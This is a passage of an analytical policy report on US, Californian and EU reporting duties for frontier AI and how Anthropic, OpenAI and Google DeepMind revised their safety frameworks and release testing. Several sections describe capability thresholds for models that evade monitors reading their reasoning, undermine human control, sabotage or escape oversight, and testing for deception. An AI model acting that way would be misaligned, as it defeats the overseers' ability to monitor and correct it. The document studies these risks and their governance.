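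The order required companies to report their tests, but it set no standard for passing them. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report. If tests revealed serious dangers, the company could still release the model as long as it reported them.

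Section 4.2 did not require companies to show that their AI systems were safe before release, though Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, made it sound as if it did. In an interview that Carrier Management (2024) reported as the duty began, he said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that "companies need to meet that bar".

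### What Commerce collected

On 29 January 2024, the day after the 90-day deadline, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results", but did not explain how. According to the September Federal Register notice, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had sent a mandatory survey on 26 January to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The bureau's press release for the same proposal, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called this a "pilot survey". Companies had to answer it, but the bureau was still working out how to run a regular reporting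 system.

The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year* (2024), published on the order's first anniversary, contains the fullest official account of what companies reported, which is one sentence long. According to that sentence, companies told the Commerce Department about their red-team test results, plans to train powerful models and large computing clusters. The White House did not say how many companies had responded, which models they described or whether any test had found a danger. It also did not mention the ownership and protection of model weights, although the order required companies to report on both.

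The administration was reporting its own success, and outsiders could not confirm all of its claims. Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracked the order, checked the 21 requirements due within the first 90 days and could verify that 11 were fully implemented and another eight were in progress. That count covers the whole order, so it gives no particular reason to doubt the survey, which Commerce later described in a formal notice.

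The table compares what the order required with what companies had already promised and what officials said they had received.

| Subject of the report | Earlier practice | Grade of change | Did the White House confirm receiving it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training plans | No promise to notify government | New | Yes |
| Protection of model weights | Some company policies included security measures | Formalised | Not mentioned |
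| Red-team results | Companies had promised red-teaming and published reports | Formalised | Yes |
| Large computing clusters | No promise to notify government | New | Yes |

### The proposed quarterly rule

The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not supply. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau to say whether it planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations or acquire a large cluster within the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions on the subjects in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer and 14 days to correct any incomplete answers.

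A company planning a training run for September would have had to declare it by 15 April. The government could then have asked about security months before the model existed. Neither SB 53 nor the companies' voluntary frameworks gave any government that much notice. After reporting a covered activity, a company with nothing new to declare would also have had to confirm that each quarter, for seven quarters in a row.

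The order covered only clusters housed in a single data centre. The proposed rule would have dropped that condition, so a company could not have avoided reporting by spreading a cluster over several sites. However, the rule would have covered only clusters with faster connections between machines than the order required. Biological models would have had a separate survey.

The bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. This range is oddly vague, given that the bureau had sent out its own survey almost eight months earlier. Perhaps the bureau did not want to reveal what companies had told it. The Defense Production Act forbids publication of such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

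It expected the reports to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of full-time work for one person. This would have been enough time to assemble records and answer questions, but not to do much new testing.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. No final rule appears to have followed. The AGORA database's entry for the rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lists it as proposed and not enacted. The quarterly reports therefore never began, and the survey is the only data collection Commerce is known to have carried out under the order.

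### Whether any model was large enough

xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26 operations, came out in February 2025, a few weeks after the revocation. No known model released while the order stood was clearly above the general threshold. Commerce came to a similar view in September 2024, when it wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". But it cited Epoch's public tracking for this, so its statement does not independently confirm Epoch's data.

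Some models may have crossed the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5 × 10^25 operations for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but both estimates are imprecise. If either is too low by a factor of 2.2, the average error of Epoch's benchmark method, that model was above the threshold. Epoch also cannot count models that companies never made public.

Release dates are a poor guide to whether this duty applied, because it covered training and plans to train. Grok-3's training took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations. If xAI had completed only 10^26 of them by 20 January 2025, when the order ended, it would have had to complete the other 3.6 × 10^26 in the 39 days to the end of February. That would have required more than 10^20 operations per second without a break, which is faster than the theoretical maximum of a cluster at the order's reporting threshold.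 So xAI had probably passed 10^26 while the order was still in force, and it would have planned the run well before that. It very likely owed Commerce a report, but whether it filed one is not public.

The testing requirement had much less to cover, because red-team results exist only once there is a model to test, and few if any finished models were above the threshold in 2024. Yet the White House said that companies had reported their results. The survey was addressed to companies rather than tied to individual models, so it may have asked about models below the threshold. Companies may also have volunteered results, or reported on models they had not released. The official statements are consistent with all three explanations.

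### Whether testing or documentation changed

The order probably did little to change how companies tested their models. It did not require them to run tests, and the 2023 White House commitments already covered two of the four subjects in section 4.2, biological and cyber risks. A developer could comply by sending Commerce results it already had. NIST's guidance might eventually have led companies to test in a common way, since the order tied later reports to it, but the duty ended too soon to tell.

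The order is more likely to have changed documentation. Each company had to answer the survey, and answering questions about training plans or computing clusters required a record that could go to a government office. Companies surely kept such records for their own purposes, so the order may have added only a summary and a recipient. The recipient still matters, because a government that knows about a large training run in advance can ask questions before release, which it cannot do if it learns of the model from a press announcement.

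The official statements describe what companies handed over. They don't compare companies' practices before and after the survey, or show that any company added a test, tightened its security or delayed a model because it had to report. The Defense Production Act's secrecy rule would probably block a freedom-of-information request for the companies' answers. Better evidence would have to come from people who saw the process, such as company staff, officials giving testimony or government auditors.

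The order covered so few finished models that the lack of visible change in 2024 is weak evidence about what effect a compute-triggered duty can have. By 2026, when California enforced the same threshold, it applied to many more models.

### What ended with the revocation

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on the first day of his second term. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that this immediately halted the safety and transparency requirements for developers. According to CIO Dive, Trump considered the reporting requirement overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. But in 2026 the administration returned to early government review of models, this time voluntary.

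The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but the Defense Production Act and the older executive order under which Commerce uses the Act's powers stayed in force. Commerce could therefore probably have kept surveying developers if the new administration had wanted it to. Instead, another order that January required officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

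The legal duty to keep the government informed certainly lapsed, but it is much less clear whether companies' own practice lapsed too. Companies had no quarterly filings to stop, and their public promises to test models and report on them did not depend on the order. A company could have stopped preparing summaries for Commerce without any outsider noticing.

### The AI Safety Institute's voluntary agreements

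The government also gained access to new models in 2024 through agreements with developers rather than as an effect of the order. In August, the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research, testing and evaluation (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The institute was to receive major new models from each company before and after their public release (ANSI, *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements*, 2024).

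Section 4.2 required companies to give Commerce accounts of their own tests. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, government staff could run tests on the models, which is a stronger check because a company's account can only cover what the company thought to look for. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding. They covered "major new models", whether or not a model's training had passed 10^26 operations. By October 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release, and the White House listed this work separately from the mandatory reports.

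Sources disagree about how much the order contributed to the institute's creation. Bloomberg Government wrote that the order had prompted it. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a looser link, noting that the government announced the institute a day after the order but set it up under Commerce's existing powers, and that the institute survived the order's repeal. The companies may still have signed partly because they expected binding rules to follow, and an agreement with a technical institute was an easy way to show good faith.

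Later events suggest that they had other reasons as well. Godoy reported for Reuters that in 2026 the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was still reviewing models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements, and had added Google, Microsoft and xAI. Government testing before release therefore continued, and expanded to more companies, after the only federal compute-triggered duty ended.

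## How developers' published safety frameworks changed

Companies' reports to the Commerce Department were secret, but their safety frameworks are public, so outsiders can compare the versions from before and after the duties began. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best test cases because all three had a framework before any of the duties applied. The comparison only covers promises. For example, a framework can show that Google promised to review certain models before its own staff used them in risky ways, but not that anyone carried out the review.

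| Developer | Last version before the duties | Document written for the laws | Voluntary framework in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | Preparedness Framework |
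| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0, 4 February 2025 (before the EU duties); 3.0, 22 September 2025 (before SB 53) | None | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 |

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published the plan 13 days before the law took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework almost five months after the law took effect and about nine weeks before the European Commission could issue fines. Marchetti's short news summary, *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, calls it the company's first public document to map its practices to both the California and EU rules. SB 53 doesn't require a separate document, so OpenAI may have relied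 on its Preparedness Framework until then.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's entire frontier AI framework in California, but in Europe it is only the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office. Where the public text lacks detail, the AI Office may therefore know more than California's regulator.

### Which risks the frameworks cover

OpenAI's new document covers exactly the four risks on the EU Code's minimum list: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracked only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

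OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, rated models on persuasion. Marchetti notes that the April 2025 version dropped the category. OpenAI brought manipulation back a year later in a document written for regulators. The Code is the most likely reason for its return, since OpenAI had chosen on its own to drop the category from its framework.

OpenAI sets out capability tiers for the other three risks but none for manipulation, the returning category, and calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing before release. This is reasonable, because a propaganda campaign may consist of thousands of messages that each look harmless. But the Code calls for measurable thresholds for every risk a company identifies, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) sets out, and OpenAI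 has published none for manipulation.

Google DeepMind went a little further. Seven weeks after the EU duties began, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced version 3.0 of its framework, which they described as an expansion of its "risk domains", including the addition of harmful manipulation. Google also calls its work on manipulation exploratory, but it defines a critical level for the risk. A model reaches that level if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a plausible result.

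According to Anthropic's announcement, its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The list does not include manipulation. The framework is broader on cyberattacks than Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research.

The two Anthropic documents also use the term catastrophe differently. The voluntary policy applies it to harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and a footnote leaves SB 53's definition to separate compliance documents. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would far exceed the law's threshold of 50 casualties but might not be a catastrophe under the policy.

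### Thresholds for action

OpenAI's tiers for biology and cyberattacks are mostly old thresholds with new names. A model reaches Tier 2 for CBRN risks if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Tier 3 if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework used nearly the same words for its "High" and "Critical" levels.

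The tiers for loss of control contain more new material. The 2025 framework had thresholds for self-improvement but treated deception and evasion mainly as subjects for research. At Tier 2, a model does long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by people or programs that read its written reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it has escaped human control. OpenAI warns that the new tiers, apart from those on self-improvement, "may evolve substantially".

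OpenAI's later framework doesn't tie particular safeguards to particular tiers. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and to decide this by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. Its 2023 framework had a simpler rule that barred the release of any model still rated "high" after safeguards.

Google's main change in version 3.1 was a lower set of thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the Critical Capability Levels, which concern severe harm, and adds Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The two kinds of level work in a similar way:

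1. Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release to see how close it is to a level.
2. If the model has reached one, staff develop safeguards and assess the risk that remains.
3. For a critical level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy.
4. An internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

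Google has set two tracked levels so far, one for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes them because they start the process before the danger becomes severe. But it notes that the CBRN levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google does not explain the boundary between the two. Google may have added the tracked CBRN level to cover disasters near California's threshold of 50 casualties, which it might not otherwise call severe, though it does not give that reason.

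A model reaches the stealth level when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. Google had defined a critical level in almost the same words in February 2025, under the name Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Version 3.1 therefore moves an existing threshold into the lower category, where staff do not have to write a safety case. Google now promises periodic risk assessments instead once a model reaches the level. Because the earlier approach to misalignment was itself exploratory, it's hard to say whether the change weakened or strengthened the framework.

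Version 3.1 of Anthropic's voluntary policy made one threshold much more exact. The policy calls for stronger protections if AI dramatically accelerates AI research, which the new version defines as doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. For example, if developers normally triple both their computation and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At double the rate of progress, two years' growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic said it clarified the definition because readers had found the old one ambiguous. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it sets thresholds, but nothing suggests that the law prompted this change.

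### Internal use, incidents and who is responsible

SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI applies its framework to models it has released and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". This wording closely follows the statute but is narrower in scope, because circumvention is the only internal risk the framework covers. The quoted wording would not cover an employee who used an unreleased model to design a weapon.

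Google had extended its safety reviews earlier, in September 2025, to large internal deployments of models that can do advanced AI research (Flynn et al., 2025). Under version 3.1 of its framework, "high-risk internal deployments" of a model that has reached the framework's capability level for AI research or stealth must wait until the governance body accepts the remaining risk. Internal use of models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks needs no such review, because Google DeepMind judges that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its own staff.

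The main change at Anthropic was voluntary reporting. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It made this promise after California had passed SB 53 but before the law took effect. Anthropic gave a technical reason, which was that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the policy's threshold for automated research. The 2026 policy turned this into regular Risk Reports covering the company's models and their safeguards.

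Developers have more clearly formalised their incident response. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) already committed the company to internal procedures for incidents, and its compliance framework now describes how the company responds to them. Under OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, staff triage a suspected incident, investigate its cause and decide whether any law requires a report. If so, they will send it "within the required deadlines", which the document doesn't specify. OpenAI's 2023 framework included safety drills and an internal fast track, but not this legal check.

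Google's framework has much less on incidents. It mentions reporting them as part of monitoring after release, and says Google will "aim to share" information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Google may keep its incident procedures in another document, but readers of the framework can't tell what Google would do when an incident occurs.

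Judging by their public descriptions, none of the three new documents creates a personally accountable safety officer. Anthropic had one before the laws, because its voluntary policy provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff can anonymously report breaches. Since April 2026, the policy has also let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

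OpenAI assigned responsibility to companies rather than people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, where its board oversees systemic risk. European regulators therefore have an identifiable board to question. Google's new governance section, a single short paragraph, states that responsibilities "are clearly defined and allocated" but does not identify who holds them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that readers cannot learn who may block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

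### Security

Google's security promise moved closer to the Code. Earlier versions of its framework recommended the second of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, for models that reached a critical level for misuse. Version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". The Code requires signatories to defend against the same two groups. Google's examples of extra measures include dedicated insider-risk teams, identity checks for staff with sensitive access, and simulated attacks by a well-resourced adversary.

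Google can still accept a lower level of security than recommended if it judges the protection adequate, for example because competitors protect similar models no better. It can also do so if it believes the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

OpenAI's document lists encryption, approval by more than one person, staff screening and regular outside testing. Most of these are ordinary practice at a large technology company. The list mentions insider threats but does not describe the outside attackers OpenAI intends to stop. Its headings show that it came from the Code. One of them, "Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", is an awkward phrase that appears in both the Code and Google's framework.

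In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its third security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to withstand. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The EU duties began less than three months later, and under the Code, signatories are expected to guard against insiders. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the protection of model weights, but it did not specify in its announcement which insiders it now plans for.

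The grades below apply to written promises. "New" means the company had not made the promise in its last framework before the EU duties began. Anthropic's column combines its compliance framework, as the company describes it, with its voluntary policy.

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Cyberattacks new as a tiered category | Manipulation new, but without tiers | Manipulation new in version 3.0 |
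| Thresholds | Research threshold made more exact, voluntarily | Biology and cyber relabelled; most loss-of-control tiers new | CBRN tracked level new; stealth level moved from a higher category |
| Internal use | Regular risk reports new, voluntarily | New, for one kind of risk | New in version 3.0; extended in 3.1 |
| Incident response | Formalised | Formalised, with a legal check added | Little detail |
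| Responsible people or bodies | Officer carried over; trust's powers new, voluntarily | Responsible legal entities new | General statement only |
| Security | Carried over, with insider coverage unclear | Formalised as a list of controls | Higher recommended level new |
| Review and explanation of changes | Public changelog carried over | Yearly review and 30-day changelog formalised | Yearly review, with a check on adherence |

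### What the companies weakened

Anthropic made the largest retreat on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Its 2025 policy had committed it, regardless of what competitors did, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The new policy replaced that commitment with a list of measures Anthropic expects to take whatever others do and a list of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

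The measures Anthropic plans to take itself can differ widely from those it recommends for the industry. For a model that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's fourth level, which aims to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the threat.

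Anthropic makes a serious argument for the change. It says that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Its policy therefore includes some commitments that apply only if competitors do the same. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", which weakens the argument because the company gave up its old promise before the circumstances that would justify breaking it. A later revision clarified that the company remains free to pause, but did not promise that it would. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that Anthropic reverse part of the rewrite.

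Other developers had already made their promises depend on what competitors did. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google considers its own release less risky if similar, poorly protected models are already available. The laws did not stop this trend, but competition explains it better than any of them does, since OpenAI adopted its clause before the duties began.

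Anthropic (2026) published the new policy and its reasons on the same day. SB 53's 30-day rule for explaining changes probably did not apply, because the policy is not Anthropic's legal compliance framework. Anthropic describes that framework as covering risk tiers, mitigations, weight security and incidents, but does not mention a pledge to stop training. If the old pledge was only ever in the voluntary policy, California law did not require Anthropic to keep it.

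Anthropic's 2026 explanation was still fuller than one it had given before any legal duty applied. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned an early promise about its fourth safety level. Anthropic's policy version page did not highlight the change, though it linked to a marked-up copy of the policy that discussed it. Either the law or the 2025 criticism may have encouraged the fuller explanation in 2026.

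Anthropic made a smaller, more ambiguous revision in May 2026, when it changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It published a marked-up copy and a one-line reason, "to better track the threat model of concern". An earlier version of the threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state programme. The new one covers models that can replace a world-leading specialist on a well-resourced team. Replacing a specialist is a higher bar than helping one, but such a team is smaller than a state programme, so the new threshold could take effect earlier or later than the old one.

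Google published version 3.1 without a press release, unlike every earlier version, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. But the framework includes a section on past changes and explains what the tracked levels are for. Google no longer promises the fixed testing schedule of its first version. Version 3.1 requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. Later versions of that model require another only if Google believes the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine its earlier conclusion.

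### Paperwork or a change in what staff must do

The new documents can be read as evidence that the laws mostly produced paperwork. Anthropic describes much of its compliance framework as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document applies relevant parts of it. Google complied, or at least intended to, without writing a second document. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* tentatively welcomes this, because its author and colleagues had already argued that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't need separate documents.

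Developers also had a ready-made structure to follow. In August 2025 METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework, drawn mainly from the Code. The template's first three headings are risk identification, risk analysis and risk acceptance determination. OpenAI's document has the same three headings in the same order, and Google's revised process starts with risk identification and ends with risk acceptance determination. The Code also requires companies to estimate when they will reach higher risk tiers, and the template has a section for this, but OpenAI's public text gives no such estimate.

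On the opposite reading, a written promise backed by a penalty changes what staff must do. Steptoe, a law firm, lists failing to publish or update a framework among the violations that California can penalise. OpenAI's document requires staff to decide every six months whether the safety report on each of the company's most capable models needs an update. They must also assess the framework every year, and if they find that the company has departed from the European Code, they must draw up a plan to correct this.

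In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the safety risk minimal, concluded that its policy needed more flexibility, and extended the testing interval to six months. If the three-month rule had been part of a framework under SB 53, the same delay could have been a violation subject to a penalty.

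The deadlines in OpenAI's document suggest that the company chose to promise less rather than make sure it tests on time. The six-month decision comes from the Code, the 30-day changelog from SB 53 and the yearly assessment from both. OpenAI added no deadline of its own. It says only that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, whereas in 2023 it promised outside audits of its scorecards. OpenAI accurately describes the document as meeting "baseline legal requirements".

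Voluntary promises can also change developers' conduct, which makes it harder to attribute changes to legal penalties. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in Google's framework, an early warning set below the critical level. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on its safeguards. No compute-triggered law in force at the time required that response.

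The legal duties changed the scope and procedures of the companies' frameworks, but not most of the danger thresholds, which the companies either carried over or revised for their own reasons. Without the Code, OpenAI would probably not have brought manipulation back into a framework, and without either law it had little reason to make an Irish board responsible for systemic risk. The Code's influence on Google's higher security level is less certain, since Google had its own reasons to fear insiders and well-funded thieves, but Google's description of the attackers matches the Code's too closely to be a coincidence.

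In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute also linked the revisions to the law. It found that Meta, xAI and the three companies above had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. But it judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, but its judgement is supported by Google's one-paragraph governance section and the lack of manipulation tiers in OpenAI's framework.

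California has so far let companies decide how much detail to include in their frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. It lists "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among the choices the state faces at the beginning of implementation, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. The report came out in November 2026, more than ten months after the first frameworks were due. A developer that wrote a vague framework in that time had to cover the topics listed in the statute, but there was no settled state standard for how much to say about each.

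## Whether testing and reporting at model release changed

A model release is outsiders' best chance to check whether a company has kept the promises in its framework. The system card shows which dangers staff tested for, who else tested the model and whether the results were published on time. If the EU duties of August 2025 or SB 53, in force since January 2026, changed what companies do at release, later cards should differ from earlier ones, although early preparation would make the difference harder to see.

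The table covers eleven releases by four developers. They are not a random sample, and five are OpenAI's. A dash means the point is unconfirmed, not that the developer did nothing.

| Model | Release | System card | Dangerous capabilities tested | Outside evaluator | Stated internal use before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Cyberattacks, among others | — | — |
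| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | Apollo Research; METR reviewed a later sabotage report | — |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Biology, chemistry, cyberattacks | — | — |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | METR | — |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | As for GPT-5 | METR | — |
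| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | 18 December 2025 | Cyberattacks, among others | — | — |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | As for GPT-5, plus sabotage | Apollo Research, CAISI, UK AISI | Staff used early versions to improve training |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | Sabotage, among others | METR reviewed the sabotage report | Staff used it to debug evaluation tools |
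| Gemini 3 Deep Think (update) | 12 February 2026 | None of its own | Google relied on Gemini 3 Pro's tests and on unpublished ones | — | — |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | Cyberattacks, among others | — | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About September 2026 | About September 2026 | Speed-up of AI research, among others | — | — |

Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

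### Late and missing cards

Two models released before the EU duties took effect drew criticism because their model cards came late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model and published its card 22 days later. xAI released Grok 4 without a card and published one 42 days later. No compute-triggered law required either card at the time, but Google had promised in its 2023 White House commitments to publish a report with each significant new model.

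xAI's next dispute concerned a rule it had just written for itself. Its August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account by a watchdog group called the Midas Project. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater risk in a model that acts on a user's behalf. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported the breach in the week Newsom signed SB 53. If the law had already been in force and had covered xAI, the release could have exposed the company to a penalty.

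A shorter gap appeared at Google after SB 53 took effect. On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons at length. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. Google later said it had also done further safety tests, but it had not published them with the update. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, and Gallagher therefore suspected that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

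SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. If Gallagher is right, Google published the report a week late. If the spokesperson was right, the report was late only if Google had substantially modified Gemini 3 Pro. Only Google has the records that would show whether it had. The test score doesn't show this, because a reasoning mode can score higher just by using more computation on each problem.

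### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that day that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company was not certain the model deserved the rating but could no longer rule out a high level of capability, because the model had passed its warning thresholds on three kinds of test: professional hacking challenges, finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI therefore applied its safeguards against misuse as a precaution.

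The dispute was about a different danger, that the model might cause harm on its own initiative. The Midas Project alleged that the high rating also required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had released the model without them. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its promise. Five days after the release, Nolan (2026) reported the allegation in the Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

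One row of a table in OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Under that row, OpenAI will require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". The report describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

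OpenAI replied that critics had misread the rule. In a system card note, it said it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts agreed, and that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

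OpenAI also made two admissions in the card that weakened this defence. It relied on proxies because it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It also monitored its own staff's use of the model only after the fact, which it said would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

Several outside readers found the rule clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, agreed, and added that OpenAI should have applied the safeguards even on its own reading. OpenAI had treated the model as high in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, and he argued that it should have treated autonomy the same way. The system card itself contained some evidence of autonomy. CAISI had seen the model make new findings on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis and at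 least 50 million tokens. This does not prove autonomy, because CAISI's experts were directing some of the work.

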